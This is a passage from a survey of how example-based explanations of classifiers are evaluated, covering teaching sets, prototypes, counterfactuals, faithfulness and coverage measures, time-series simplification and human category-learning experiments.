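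A second prototype for the no class helps her a lot. The best two for that class are 2 and 9. Together with 5 for the yes class, they let her get at least nine numbers right (7 is equally far from 5 and 9, so she has to guess). The cautious learner still has twelve possible ranges after the same three examples, so how good these prototypes are depends on which learner sees them.

A single counterfactual shows one edge of the range. The counterfactual of 4 is 3, and this pair leaves seven possible ranges, all starting at 4. The counterfactual of 5 is also 3, so adding 5 to the examples only reduces the seven ranges to six. If the teacher explains 7 instead of 5, the counterfactual is 8, and the four examples 3, 4, 7 and 8 form the teaching set. Two counterfactuals can be as good as a teaching set if someone picks the right queries, but applicants who ask about their own cases don't coordinate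 their queries.

The teacher could also take 5 as the query and show the nearest counterfactual in each direction, 3 and 8. If the learner treats these as ordinary examples, six ranges remain possible. But if she knows that each is the nearest counterfactual in its direction, she can infer that 4, 6 and 7 have the same label as 5, which gives her the whole rule from three examples.

### What a wrong guess about the learner costs

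The teacher chose 6 and 7 as the teaching set for the classifier with a cut-off at 7, for a learner who considers only cut-offs. If she actually considers ranges, she learns that the range starts at 7 but not whether it ends at 7, 8, 9 or 10, so four rules remain instead of one. If she prefers the narrowest range, she labels only 7 as yes and gets seven of the ten numbers right. If she picks one of the four ranges at random, she gets 8.5 right on average.

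She does worse if she suspects that f separates odd numbers from even ones. The pair 6 (no) and 7 (yes) fits the rule "odd numbers are yes". That rule agrees with f only on 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so she is right half the time, no better than chance.

One more example, 10 (yes), fixes both problems. It shows that the range goes all the way up, and it contradicts the odd-number rule. A learner who considers only cut-offs loses only the time it takes to read it. But the teacher has to have thought of ranges and odd numbers to choose this example. In the worst case, a teacher who can't list what the learner might believe has to show every input.

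The opposite mistake can't be fixed with more examples. Suppose f labels 4 to 7 yes and the learner considers only cut-offs. No cut-off fits the four examples of the teaching set, because 7 is a yes and 8 is a no. Her best option is a cut-off at 4, which gets seven numbers right. If she has seen only 3 and 4, she will adopt that rule with full confidence because it fits both examples.

Real learners differ from the teacher's model in less regular ways. In the experiment with photographs of barns and flagpoles, Yang and colleagues used a simulated learner to choose the examples, then checked whether its success predicted the participants' success. It did on trials where the classifier was right, even after they controlled for the classifier's accuracy on each category. But participants most needed help on trials where the classifier was wrong, and there the researchers found no significant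 relation (p = 0.89).

### Three kinds of faithfulness

A survey, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), found no methods for evaluating explanations by example. There were in fact some already, and there are more now, but researchers use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" for quite different things. It helps to separate three:

- Label faithfulness: every example has the label that f gives it.
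- Rule faithfulness: the rule the learner infers agrees with f. This is what faithfulness has meant so far.
- Feature faithfulness: the examples reveal which features f uses.

Label faithfulness is the easiest to achieve, because the bank only has to run f on every example. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) argue in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper that introduced DiCE, that counterfactuals are always accurate about the model because they are its direct outputs, whereas a simplified copy of the model misrepresents it. This is true of the labels, but examples 2 and 7 also have the correct labels, and they led the nearest-neighbour learner to two wrong answers.

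Validity, the measure for counterfactuals, is the number of distinct counterfactuals that f labels differently from the query, divided by k, the number the method returned. DiCE scored close to 100% on four datasets. Comparable methods without its diversity term did worse as k grew, partly because they returned duplicates. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) proposes a similar measure for examples meant to illustrate a given label, the average loss between that label and f's predictions for them. The numbers 8, 9 and 10 would get a perfect score as examples of yes, and would still get one if the cut-off were at 1.

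Measuring rule faithfulness requires a learner, and most researchers use a program. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, study someone who collects counterfactuals from an online classifier and trains a copy of it. They measure how often the copy agrees with the original. Training the copy on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary examples causes what they call a decision boundary shift. The nearest-neighbour learner with 2 and 7 made the same mistake. Training tends to keep the copy's boundary well away from every example, but a counterfactual lies almost on the original boundary, so the copy's boundary ends up too far from it.

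Their remedy gives counterfactuals a separate label and penalises the copy only if it puts them on the wrong side of its boundary, so the boundary can lie right next to them. With 400 queries on DCCC, a credit-card dataset, this raised agreement on real test cases from 89% to 99%. On census income data, agreement rose from 91% to 94% on real cases and from 84% to 91% on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space. The copy didn't have to be built like the original, since adding an extra layer to it lowered agreement on real cases by at most two percentage points. A person would presumably also benefit from knowing which examples are counterfactuals, so a bank that shows one should say that it is one.

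Mothilal and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour learner as a stand-in for the user. It is given the query and up to ten counterfactuals, and then labels 1,000 random inputs within a set distance of the query. It was about as accurate as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the query using 5,000 samples. Its accuracy depends on the distance, though. With 2 and 7 as examples, the learner is right about every number within 2 of the query, because they are all clear cases of no. It makes its two mistakes on 5 and 6, which are tested only at larger distances. Mothilal and colleagues use three distances, and say that their measures can't replace experiments with people.

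A different approach is to check what an explanation implies about other inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures, one of which is consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same label. If each number's explanation is its nearest prototype, and the prototypes are 3 and 8, the numbers 1 to 5 share the explanation 3 and are all labelled no. The numbers 6 to 10 share the explanation 8, but 6 is labelled no and the rest are labelled yes. Consistency is therefore 84%, compared with 100% when the prototypes are 4 and 9.

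Sufficiency is the probability that an input to which the explanation applies has the same label as the query. A counterfactual explanation is taken to apply to every input closer to the query than the counterfactual is, so an exact nearest counterfactual always scores 100%. But for the query 6, the only input that close is 6 itself, so an explanation can score perfectly while giving almost no information. It has also been proved that if every input gets its own explanation, no finite sample can show whether the explanations are faithful. Counterfactuals often have this problem, since two applicants rarely get exactly the same one. In the experiments, counterfactuals were therefore grouped by the direction in which each feature changed.

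Feature faithfulness is the hardest to achieve with examples alone. In the one cut-off case, f uses the size of the number. But neighbouring numbers such as 6 and 7 always differ in parity as well as size, so the closest possible counterfactual can't separate the two features. The prototypes 3 (no) and 8 (yes) fit the rule "even numbers are yes". The prototypes 3 (no) and 9 (yes) happen to rule out both that rule and "odd numbers are yes".

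Most published tests of feature faithfulness were designed for explanations that name features. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) changes the features that an explanation picks out and counts how often this changes the label given by f. A bank could apply this test to what the officer says she has learned. If she thinks f depends on whether a number is odd or even, the bank can show her that 2 and 3 get the same label and that 6 and 8 get different labels. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) applies a related test to prototypes, deleting features to see whether they matter to the model. Its prototypes summarise how strongly the model relied on different concepts, so they contain information about features that a plain example lacks.

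A published measure called fidelity fits none of the three kinds exactly. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) trains a copy of f from a different random starting point and counts how many of the counterfactuals that change f's label also change the copy's. An invisible change that alters f's label but not the copy's would lower the score, even though it shows something true about f. The score is useful for finding counterfactuals that reflect the main pattern in f, but a low score doesn't mean an explanation is false.

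### Coverage of the data and of the boundary

An explanation covers the data if most inputs that occur are similar to one of its examples. It covers the boundary if it has examples close to every place where the label changes. For the classifier with one cut-off, the examples 6 and 7 cover the boundary perfectly but don't cover the data well. The average distance from an input to the closest example is 2.1, and the input 1 is 5 away. The prototypes 3 and 8 reduce the average to 1.2, but they are five apart, with the cut-off between them.

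Prototypes can cover the data well without leading to good predictions. Yang and colleagues point out in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization* that the designers of MMD-critic had to add a nearest-neighbour classifier to get from prototypes that match the data to predicted classes. The officer has to take that step herself. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* uses one score for how well prototypes model the data and another for faithfulness.

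For counterfactuals, coverage usually means the share of cases for which a good counterfactual exists, which Keane and Smyth call explanatory coverage. In the one cut-off case it is 100%, since each of the ten numbers has a counterfactual that differs in the only feature. Everyone who asks can therefore get an explanation, though each explanation may cover little. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, a survey of 100 methods, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) list the testing of coverage as one of five weak points in the field. They want a method to produce good counterfactuals and avoid bad ones over a representative set of problems, and cite a finding that up to 36% of the counterfactuals from some methods lie outside the distribution of the data.

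Dissanayake and Dutta's theory gives an exact meaning to coverage of the boundary. Counterfactuals form a δ-cover if every point on the boundary is within a distance δ of one of them. Suppose the copy gives each counterfactual the same probability as f does. At any point on the boundary, the two probabilities then differ by at most

(γ₁ + γ₂) · δ

where γ₁ and γ₂ are limits on how fast the outputs of f and the copy can change. If neither output rises by more than 0.1 per unit of distance and δ is 0.5, the difference is at most 0.1. Well-spread counterfactuals therefore control the error everywhere on the boundary, while ten counterfactuals for similar applicants may all lie on the same small part of it.

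The number of counterfactuals needed to reveal the boundary depends on its shape. If the boundary is flat, one closest counterfactual reveals all of it, because the line from the query to the counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle. If the bank explains only refusals, a random query produces a counterfactual only when f refuses it. When f refuses 60% of inputs, the chance of getting at least one counterfactual is 60% after one query and about 94% after three.

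Curved boundaries are much harder. If the approved region is convex and smooth, the average disagreement shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of queries and d the number of features. Halving the disagreement then takes twice as many queries with three features, 32 times as many with eleven, and about a thousand times as many with 21. An officer can't study that many examples. (Dissanayake and Dutta's own tests on spheres did somewhat better than the formula.)

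All this assumes that the counterfactuals lie close to the boundary. Many methods also aim for plausible or robust counterfactuals, which often lie further inside the approved region. With 100 queries on the HELOC credit data, the copy agreed with the original on 95% of real cases when the counterfactuals were the closest possible, but on only 80% when a generative model had produced them.

### What each method can secure

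The table brings the conditions together. It assumes that the teacher can run f on any input.

| | Teaching set | Prototypes | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label faithfulness | Yes, if the labels come from f and not from the archive | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the search checks each result with f |
| Rule faithfulness | Yes, if f is among the rules the learner considers and the teacher knows what the others are | Only if the learner goes by the nearest prototype and the midpoints happen to fall near the boundary | Near the query, if the learner knows that the counterfactual is the closest; elsewhere, only if she also knows the form of the rule |
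| Feature faithfulness | Yes, if the teacher counts rules about other features among those to eliminate | Only by luck | If only one feature changes, it shows that this feature matters, but not that the others don't |
| Coverage of the data | Only by accident | Yes, with enough prototypes for each separate group | No, unless the queries are well spread |
| Coverage of the boundary | As much as the learner needs to infer the rule | Only by accident | One place per query |

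Prototypes and counterfactuals have nearly opposite weaknesses, which suggests showing both. In the one cut-off case, showing the prototypes 3 and 9 together with 6 and its counterfactual 7 gives the learner the exact cut-off, lets her rule out the odd and even rules, and puts an example within 2 of every number. If she considers ranges, only two remain, one ending at 9 and the other at 10. This takes four examples. A set of three, 6, 7 and 10, identifies the rule for all the learners considered so far but leaves the number 1 far from any example.

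Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes*, tried such a combination with programs as learners. They describe counterfactuals as informative but less representative, belonging partly to both classes. For each class, they compute a kind of average of the distributions of its ordinary examples and of the counterfactuals, giving more weight to the ordinary examples. The copied classifier gives each new input the label of the closer average. With 300 queries, it agreed with the original classifier on 93% or 94% of cases in each of four datasets. Dissanayake and Dutta's method reached 87% to 90%, and treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples reached 85% to 88%. The gap over Dissanayake and Dutta's method widened when that method used more complex networks, which overfitted when there were few queries. Similarly, two examples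 that would be enough for a learner who considers only cut-offs can be too few for one who considers ranges.

The direction of this result is plausible, but its size needs an independent check. The original classifiers were all simple and linear, which should suit a method that represents each class by one average. Also, the figures for treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples with 500 queries, and their margins of error, are the same as those Dissanayake and Dutta had published for a neural network with 400 queries. A bank could not show these prototypes to an officer as they are, because each one is a distribution of artificial cases.

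## Few examples or simple examples

A small set of examples can still be hard to read. A loan officer might get more from half a dozen short loan files than from two with 40 figures each. The teaching size of f accounts for this because it is the smallest total complexity of any teaching set for f. *The Teaching Size* (2019), by Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, is about this idea and is among the earliest of the University of Bergen's *Papers* on explainable AI.

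### Three examples that cost less than two

Suppose again that f approves exactly the applicants with a steady job, and that the officer suspects one of seven facts decides the outcome. Ben's and Carla's applications together eliminated all six wrong rules. Now suppose Ben and Carla applied for business loans, on forms with 40 figures, while Ana and two new applicants, Dev and Eve, used a short form with ten.

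| | Figures on the form | f | Rules eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40 | approved | home, married, city |
| Carla | 40 | refused | savings, over 40, degree |
| Ana | 10 | approved | home, married, savings, over 40 |
| Dev | 10 | approved | city |
| Eve | 10 | refused | degree |

Ben and Carla are still the smallest teaching set, but the officer has to read 80 figures on their forms. Ana, Dev and Eve eliminate the same six rules with only 30 figures. No two of the short forms eliminate all six, and any set with a long form has at least 40 figures, so the teaching size is 30 while the teaching dimension is two.

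The greedy method now picks, at each step, the example that eliminates the most remaining rules per figure. It still starts with Ana, then picks Dev over Ben because both would eliminate only "city" and Dev's form is a quarter as long as Ben's. Starting with Ana led to one example too many when the bank counted examples, but it now leads to the best set.

All this depends on how the bank measures complexity. Turning to a new applicant also takes some effort. If that effort equals reading c figures, the two long forms take as much effort as reading 80 + 2c figures and the three short ones 30 + 3c, so the long forms take less effort when c is above 50. A value that high seems like a lot for a loan application, but it might be realistic if each example came with a story the officer had to remember.

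The bank could also keep Ben and shorten his form by leaving out the fields that don't matter. But f needs a value in every field, so it can't label the shortened form, and the choice of fields would already reveal much of the rule to the officer. Curves are easier to simplify, because a simplified curve is still a complete input that f can label.

### Replacing a curve with straight lines

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heartbeat or the power a car draws while it charges. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024) warns against expecting high accuracy from its own users because time series are notoriously hard for people to interpret. Røkholt's master's thesis, *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry* (2026), gives several reasons for this difficulty. A series may have thousands of points and several signals at once, and what happens at one moment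 may depend on something much earlier. The meaning of a rise or dip also depends on context. A drop in charging power is normal when a car's battery is almost full, but the same drop at 40% charge might indicate a fault.

Giving people more freedom to explore doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool that let users inspect a classifier and form their own idea of how it works, but users without expertise couldn't make use of it.

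Optimal Robust Simplifications (ORS) replaces a curve with a few straight segments. Suppose a charging session has six power readings: 50, 51, 49, 50, 30 and 10 kilowatts. The classifier labels the session normal because the power holds steady before it falls, but would label it abnormal if the power fell from the start.

The first step is to find simple curves that resemble the original. A program keeps some of the readings and draws straight lines between them, extending the first and last lines to the ends of the series. Marti-Perez and colleagues call this part Optimal Simplification and give its objective, which is to minimise

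D(x, x′) + α · k

where D(x, x′) is the sum of the squared differences between the readings of the original curve x and those of the simplified curve x′, k is the number of segments and α is the penalty for each segment. For the six readings, the candidates that can win are:

| Segments | Squared differences | Total at α = 0.1 | α = 10 | α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0 | **0.4** | 40 | 4,000 |
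| Two | 2 | 2.2 | **22** | 2,002 |
| One | 427 | 427.1 | 437 | **1,427** |

The curve with two segments stays at 50 for four readings and then falls to 10. The single segment passes through the second and fifth readings and falls steadily from 58 to 23. Optimal Simplification always finds the best curve for a given α, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the length of a series multiplies the running time by about eight.

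The second step is to run f on each candidate and discard those whose label differs from the original's. The single segment falls from the start, so f labels it abnormal and the program drops it, however simple it is.

The third step is to prefer candidates that keep their label under small perturbations. One can shift the readings of a simplified curve slightly up or down a hundred times and count how often f gives the same label. If one candidate keeps its label 95 times and another only 60, the first is the better choice, even if the second is somewhat closer to the original.

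A curve that passes the second step has the label that f actually gives it, so it is faithful in that sense even though no car ever charged that way. It also works rather like a semi-factual, because removing the small wobble between 49 and 51 didn't change the label, so the wobble was not what made this session normal. But a wobble could still matter in another session, such as during the final fall in power, and someone who has only seen straight lines would have no reason to look for one.

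The third step also has a drawback. A curve whose label flips at the slightest change is a bad example of a clear case, because the person can't see how fragile the label is. But such a curve lies close to the decision boundary, where a cautious learner needs examples. Preferring robust curves moves the examples away from the boundary, much as the penalty for wrong covering does with prototypes.

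### Complexity and loyalty

To measure how well a simplification method works for a given f, Marti-Perez and colleagues take a random sample of curves with n readings each and compute

complexity = average of (readings kept in x′) / n

loyalty = (number of curves x for which f(x′) = f(x)) / (number of curves)

Loyalty differs from faithfulness because it compares two labels from f and involves no learner. It can also be trivially high. If f labels 90 of 100 curves normal and a method flattens every curve into a line that f labels normal, loyalty is 90%. The paper therefore also uses kappa loyalty, (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the loyalty and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example p₀ and pₑ are both 0.9, so kappa loyalty is zero.

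They compared Optimal Simplification with three faster methods. Ramer-Douglas-Peucker draws a line from the first reading to the last, finds the reading farthest from the line and, if it is too far away, splits the curve there and repeats the process on both parts. Visvalingam-Whyatt repeatedly removes the reading that forms the smallest triangle with its two neighbours. Bottom-Up starts with tiny pieces and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that a single line fits best. None of the four methods uses f while simplifying, so loyalty measures how often the label stays the same without being enforced.

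The test used 28 public datasets with fewer than 200 readings per curve. For each dataset, the researchers trained a neural network as f and simplified 100 curves at 100 levels of detail. On average, the methods had to keep these shares of the readings:

| Loyalty | Optimal Simplification | Ramer-Douglas-Peucker | Visvalingam-Whyatt | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
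| 90% | 17% | 19% | 19% | 30% |
| 95% | 22% | 26% | 25% | 39% |

Part of Bottom-Up's poor result comes from the way the paper counts segments, which includes the short gaps between the pieces that Bottom-Up fits.

The results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset with 150 readings per curve, Ramer-Douglas-Peucker needed only two segments for 95% loyalty. On another with 131 readings, Optimal Simplification needed 61 segments, so it barely simplified the curves. The methods did best on series that repeat themselves, drift over time and are fairly predictable. On the four datasets with all three properties, about 5% of the readings were enough for 95% loyalty.

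Marti-Perez and colleagues also built a tool in which the user chooses a loyalty, such as 90%, and sees simplified prototypes with their classes. But loyalty is an average over many curves, so it doesn't guarantee that the few on the screen keep their originals' labels. At 90% loyalty, if errors are independent, the chance that all of eight simplified prototypes keep their labels is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The tool could avoid wrong labels by running f on the eight curves before showing them, as ORS does.

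### The simplest curve for f may not suit the learner

A curve simplified to very few segments can keep its label and still be a poor example. Marti-Perez and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 four simplified prototypes of each of two classes and asked it to label 50 new curves, simplified in the same way. They counted an answer as correct if it matched f's label for the original curve. Even a learner who knew f perfectly could therefore score no higher than the loyalty of the test curves, which is the share that keep their label when simplified.

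Accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the curves gained detail. The best accuracy averaged 82% over eight datasets, with an average of 39% of the readings kept. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, which has 96 readings per curve, GPT-4.1 was most accurate with 53 segments, although 12 were enough for 95% loyalty. On a dataset from a Sony robot, it was most accurate with 26 segments, slightly fewer than the 31 needed for 95% loyalty. The number of segments that preserves f's label therefore doesn't reliably predict the number the learner needs. The best scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest score from many levels of detail, with only 50 test curves per level.

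The project also tested people. They saw labelled prototypes and then classified ten new curves. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, quote the scores of participants who saw the original curves, which are the scores that simplified curves would have to beat:

| Dataset | Readings per curve | Classes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
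| Chinatown | 24 | 2 | 66% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 70 | 2 | 72% |
| ECG200 | 96 | 2 | 72% |
| UMD | 150 | 3 | 96% |

People did best on the longest curves and worst on the shortest, even though the longest had three classes to choose from. The number of readings in a curve evidently doesn't measure how hard it is for people. A long curve with one obvious bump may be easier than a short one with a slight difference at the start. Simplification helps only if it removes distracting detail and keeps the difference people need to see.

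Martí-Pérez and colleagues instead made the difference explicit by having a language model write a short rule for each class from three prototypes. Twenty computer science students and people with similar training each did one task with the prototypes alone and one with the rules added. On Chinatown, where the rule was roughly that one class starts near zero and the other clearly above it, agreement with f rose from 80% to 93% with the rules. On ECG200 it rose only from 77% to 79%, while average confidence went from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The ECG200 rules used words such as "often" and "sharp", which are easy to read but don't specify how sharp a rise has to be. The exact figures are uncertain, since there were only ten people per condition on each dataset. But a rule that makes people much more confident and hardly more accurate is a bad simplification, because they will be less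 inclined to check their answers.

Complexity also depends on the form in which a learner receives an example. *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bergen project, studies how complex a drawing has to be for a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, to identify it. The paper finds that relative complexity doesn't depend on the format, so if a bicycle takes a more complex drawing than a cup in one format, it should also take a more complex one in another. A teacher could then rank concepts by difficulty once and use the ranking for several formats. But the result covers only the ranking, so a drawing simple enough in one format may not be simple enough in another, and people may rank the concepts differently.

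### A lesson about charging cars

Røkholt used simplified curves to explain a classifier of electric-car charging sessions, with data from the charging company Eviny. A neural network forecasts how each session will continue, and the classifier labels the session abnormal if the forecast errors are too large. A session can therefore look ordinary and still be labeled abnormal, which people might not expect.

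The lesson takes three steps to prepare:

1. ORS simplifies the charging curves without changing the labels f gives them.
2. The simplified curves go into a pool that is balanced between normal and abnormal sessions.
3. A facility-location rule selects a set that represents as much of the pool as possible with little repetition.

Røkholt calls the result a teaching set, but facility location is also a standard method for choosing prototypes, and it doesn't account for which wrong rules a learner might hold. It may therefore leave out an unusual session that would correct a common mistake and include a typical session that corrects none. The selection covers the data well, but an experiment would have to test whether a learner can infer f from it.

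The examples are simple but not few, since one of the teaching sets has at least 60. The thesis prints four normal and four abnormal sessions from that set, each with a value k that appears to be the number of segments. The normal sessions have k values of 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the abnormal ones 12, 12, 4 and 4. If the rest of the set is similar, a learner might conclude that f labels every jagged curve abnormal. That may often be right, because jagged curves are hard to forecast, but it would fail for a smooth curve in which the power drops at 40% charge. Simplifying the curves makes this mistake easier to make, because it leaves the number of bends as the most visible difference between the two classes.

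The learners in Røkholt's experiment were instances of GPT-5-nano, a small language model that also accepts images. They first took an exam in which they predicted f's labels for a balanced set of sessions. Five groups then went through the examples, wrote down a final rule and used it in a second exam. The sixth group was a baseline without the lesson. The five groups saw only simplified curves, only the original curves, or the two overlaid, and the order was either a planned curriculum or random.

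The experiment measured the effect of a lesson against the baseline:

teaching effect = (accuracy after − accuracy before) − (average change in the baseline group)

The subtraction removes any improvement that comes merely from taking a second exam. Røkholt concludes that both the form of the curves and their order influenced accuracy after the lesson. This conclusion needs some caution because the groups did not all follow the same routine. Four had a checkpoint after every tenth example, and the fifth had its own instructions for responding to each example. Any difference between the fifth group and another could therefore come from the instructions rather than the curves.

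Røkholt's own main reservation is that frozen language models are a limited substitute for human learners. A frozen model's parameters don't change during the lesson, so it only works with the text and images it has been given. This matters especially when testing simplicity, because curves are simplified to spare a person's working memory, and a model that still has all the examples in its input needs that help less. Simplified curves might therefore help people without helping the model, or the other way round.

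The thesis also has no accuracy figures for anomaly detection, and Røkholt chose the final scoring method by judgement. This would be a serious gap in a test of the detector, but it matters less here because the learners had to predict f's labels, whether or not those labels were correct. The operator would still want to know whether f is worth learning.

### Fewer prototypes and fewer changes

For prototypes, simplicity usually means showing fewer of them. This can leave a separate group within a class without a prototype. It happened to one side of the "no" class when f labelled only the numbers from 4 to 7 "yes".

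Yet more prototypes are not always better. In their work on written rules, Martí-Pérez and colleagues also varied how many prototypes the language model saw before it wrote the rules. A language model then applied the rules to 100 new curves, and agreed with f this often:

| Prototypes per class | Chinatown | UMD | ECG200 | SonyAIBORobotSurface1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 91% | 69% | 70% | 60% |
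| Three | 97% | 92% | 67% | 57% |
| Five | 93% | 92% | 71% | 47% |

Only UMD shows a clear gain, from one prototype to three. The paper suggests that redundant prototypes can blur the difference between the classes, which would explain the fall on the robot data. But the robot results with three prototypes varied by about 11 percentage points between runs, so some of the fall may be chance. A person also has more to remember with five curves than with three, which this test doesn't measure.

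Using fewer prototypes does not simplify the ones that remain. A typical heartbeat still has 96 readings. Simplifying each prototype can help, but reducing both the number of prototypes and their detail can also cause a problem. If the learner sees only one curve per class, with most of its detail removed, they can no longer tell which features the class has in common and which belong only to that curve.

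A counterfactual is simple if it differs from the query in few features. The applicant already knows her own application, so she only has to take in the changes, and even a form with 100 fields can have a very simple counterfactual. But a simpler counterfactual may be farther from the query. At the bank that awards points, for example, income had to rise much more when it was the only feature changed than when debts changed too.

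The usual count of changed features works badly for curves. Changing three scattered readings out of 96 is sparse, but a person may not even notice it. Raising 20 consecutive readings by the same amount counts as 20 changes, although the person sees only one. Counting the segments that differ would make more sense.

Simplifying the query and its counterfactual separately can create differences that don't affect the label. Suppose f labels one charging session abnormal because of a dip in the middle, and labels the same session without the dip normal. The program may place the final bend at 40 minutes in one simplified curve and at 45 in the other because those positions fit each curve best. Someone comparing the curves could then conclude that f's label depends on when the power starts to fall. To prevent this, the program can keep readings at the same times in both curves and run f on the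 simplified pair to check that the labels still differ.

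## Boundary cases or typical cases in human category learning

The smallest teaching set for a single cut-off is the pair of cases on either side of it, such as the numbers 6 and 7, whereas prototypes lie well inside each class. Several experiments with human teachers and learners have compared these two kinds of example. The labels in these experiments come from a rule that the researchers or the participants chose, not from a trained classifier, so the results concern how people teach and learn categories in general.

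### Where people begin when they teach

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first laid out cards with photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The participant then showed the robot one card at a time and said its label, using as few cards as seemed necessary. The robot followed movements with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing.

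If the robot considered only cut-offs along the ruler, the two cards next to the boundary would have been enough. Participants used about eight on average, and nobody began at or near the boundary. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with another object. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

Fourteen participants showed clear cases of both classes and then moved towards the boundary. Another fourteen worked along the scale from one end to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. Khan and colleagues sorted most participants by whether their first two cards had different labels, so the split between the two larger groups is rough.

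Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested whether advice changes how people teach. In their first online experiment, 160 people taught a program to recognize a type of face, such as an angry one. The faces had 8 or 16 yes-or-no features, only some of which mattered. Half the participants received no advice. The others were told to show an angry face, then another with every irrelevant feature reversed, and then faces that were not angry because of just one feature.

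| | No advice | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who taught the exact rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Participants who did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |
| Program's accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The program answered "not sure" unless all its remaining rules gave the same answer, and "not sure" answers counted against its accuracy. In a second experiment, another 40 people received only a general tip to vary the angry faces and make the other faces almost angry. The tip also helped, but less than the full instructions, partly because it left out how many examples to give.

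In two more experiments, with 40 people each, participants taught a nearest-neighbour program to recognise pictures of polar bears or the letter alpha drawn with a mouse. Without advice, many started with typical or obvious examples. With the polar bear pictures, advice to choose borderline cases made the program more accurate after five pictures (p = 0.046), but the gap closed by the end of the lesson. With the drawn letters, the advantage remained at the end.

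These experiments show that borderline cases work well for teaching certain programs, which may not learn the way people do. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the participants may have taught the program as they would teach a person. Some participants also misjudged which cases were borderline. Several who had received the advice chose a picture of a panda, which looks similar to a polar bear to people, but the program compared only colours, so the panda wasn't borderline for it. A loan officer could similarly misjudge which applications are borderline for a classifier f.

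### When the learner doesn't know which feature matters

Each teacher in the robot experiment had arranged the objects by a single quality, but a toothbrush and a building also differ in colour, material and price. Khan and colleagues suggest that the teachers allowed for these other differences, perhaps unconsciously. They support the idea with a model of a learner who considers one feature at a time and picks at random from the cut-offs that fit the examples.

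Let every feature run from 0 to 1, with the true cut-off at ½ on one of them. The teacher shows a positive example with value a on this feature and a negative one with value b. The cut-offs that still fit lie between b and a, a stretch of length a − b. On each irrelevant feature, the cut-offs between the two examples' values also fit, and c is the total length of these stretches. A rule about an irrelevant feature is right half the time, so the learner's expected error is

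((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2 · (a − b + c))

If there are no irrelevant features, c is zero and the error shrinks as both examples approach the boundary. With nine irrelevant features that have random values, c averages 3. A pair right at the boundary then leaves almost only rules about irrelevant features, and the error is 50%. The best pair is close to the extremes, with a = 0.94 and b = 0.06, but its error is still 44%.

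This gain is small and depends on how the learner guesses. The extreme pair only leaves more possible rules about the right feature, so a learner who guesses at random is more likely to pick one of them, but a cautious learner would not benefit. It doesn't eliminate more rules about irrelevant features than the boundary pair does.

As the lesson continues, c falls quickly, because random values on an irrelevant feature rarely keep matching the labels. With ten features in all and c at its average, the formula gives these best positions for successive pairs:

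| Pair | Average c | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Fifth | 0.006 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The participants who started with clear cases of both classes moved towards the boundary in broadly the same way as the model. This resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because its speed of approach depends on the assumed number of features, which nobody knows for real objects.

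The model also predicts that people will start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features, which Khan and colleagues left for later work. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, came close to these conditions in a study where 481 participants taught a robot which car prices were acceptable. Each example was just a number, and participants knew that the robot considered only cut-offs or, in another version, only ranges. With a limit of $19,000, the best teaching set was $19,000 (acceptable) and $19,001 (not acceptable). Even without irrelevant features, not everyone taught ideally. In a pilot, the way people taught suggested that they understood the task only superficially, and fewer found the best set for a range than for a cut-off.

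*When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2012) provides more direct evidence about learners. One group of students trained only on hard cases close to the boundary. Another group began with exaggerated differences, which became smaller as training went on. Both groups then took the same test of hard cases.

| What the students judged | Students | Score after hard cases only | Score after easy cases first |
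|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone | 68 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Length of a line | 34 | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| Type of cartoon demon | 35 | 49.0% | 69.0% |

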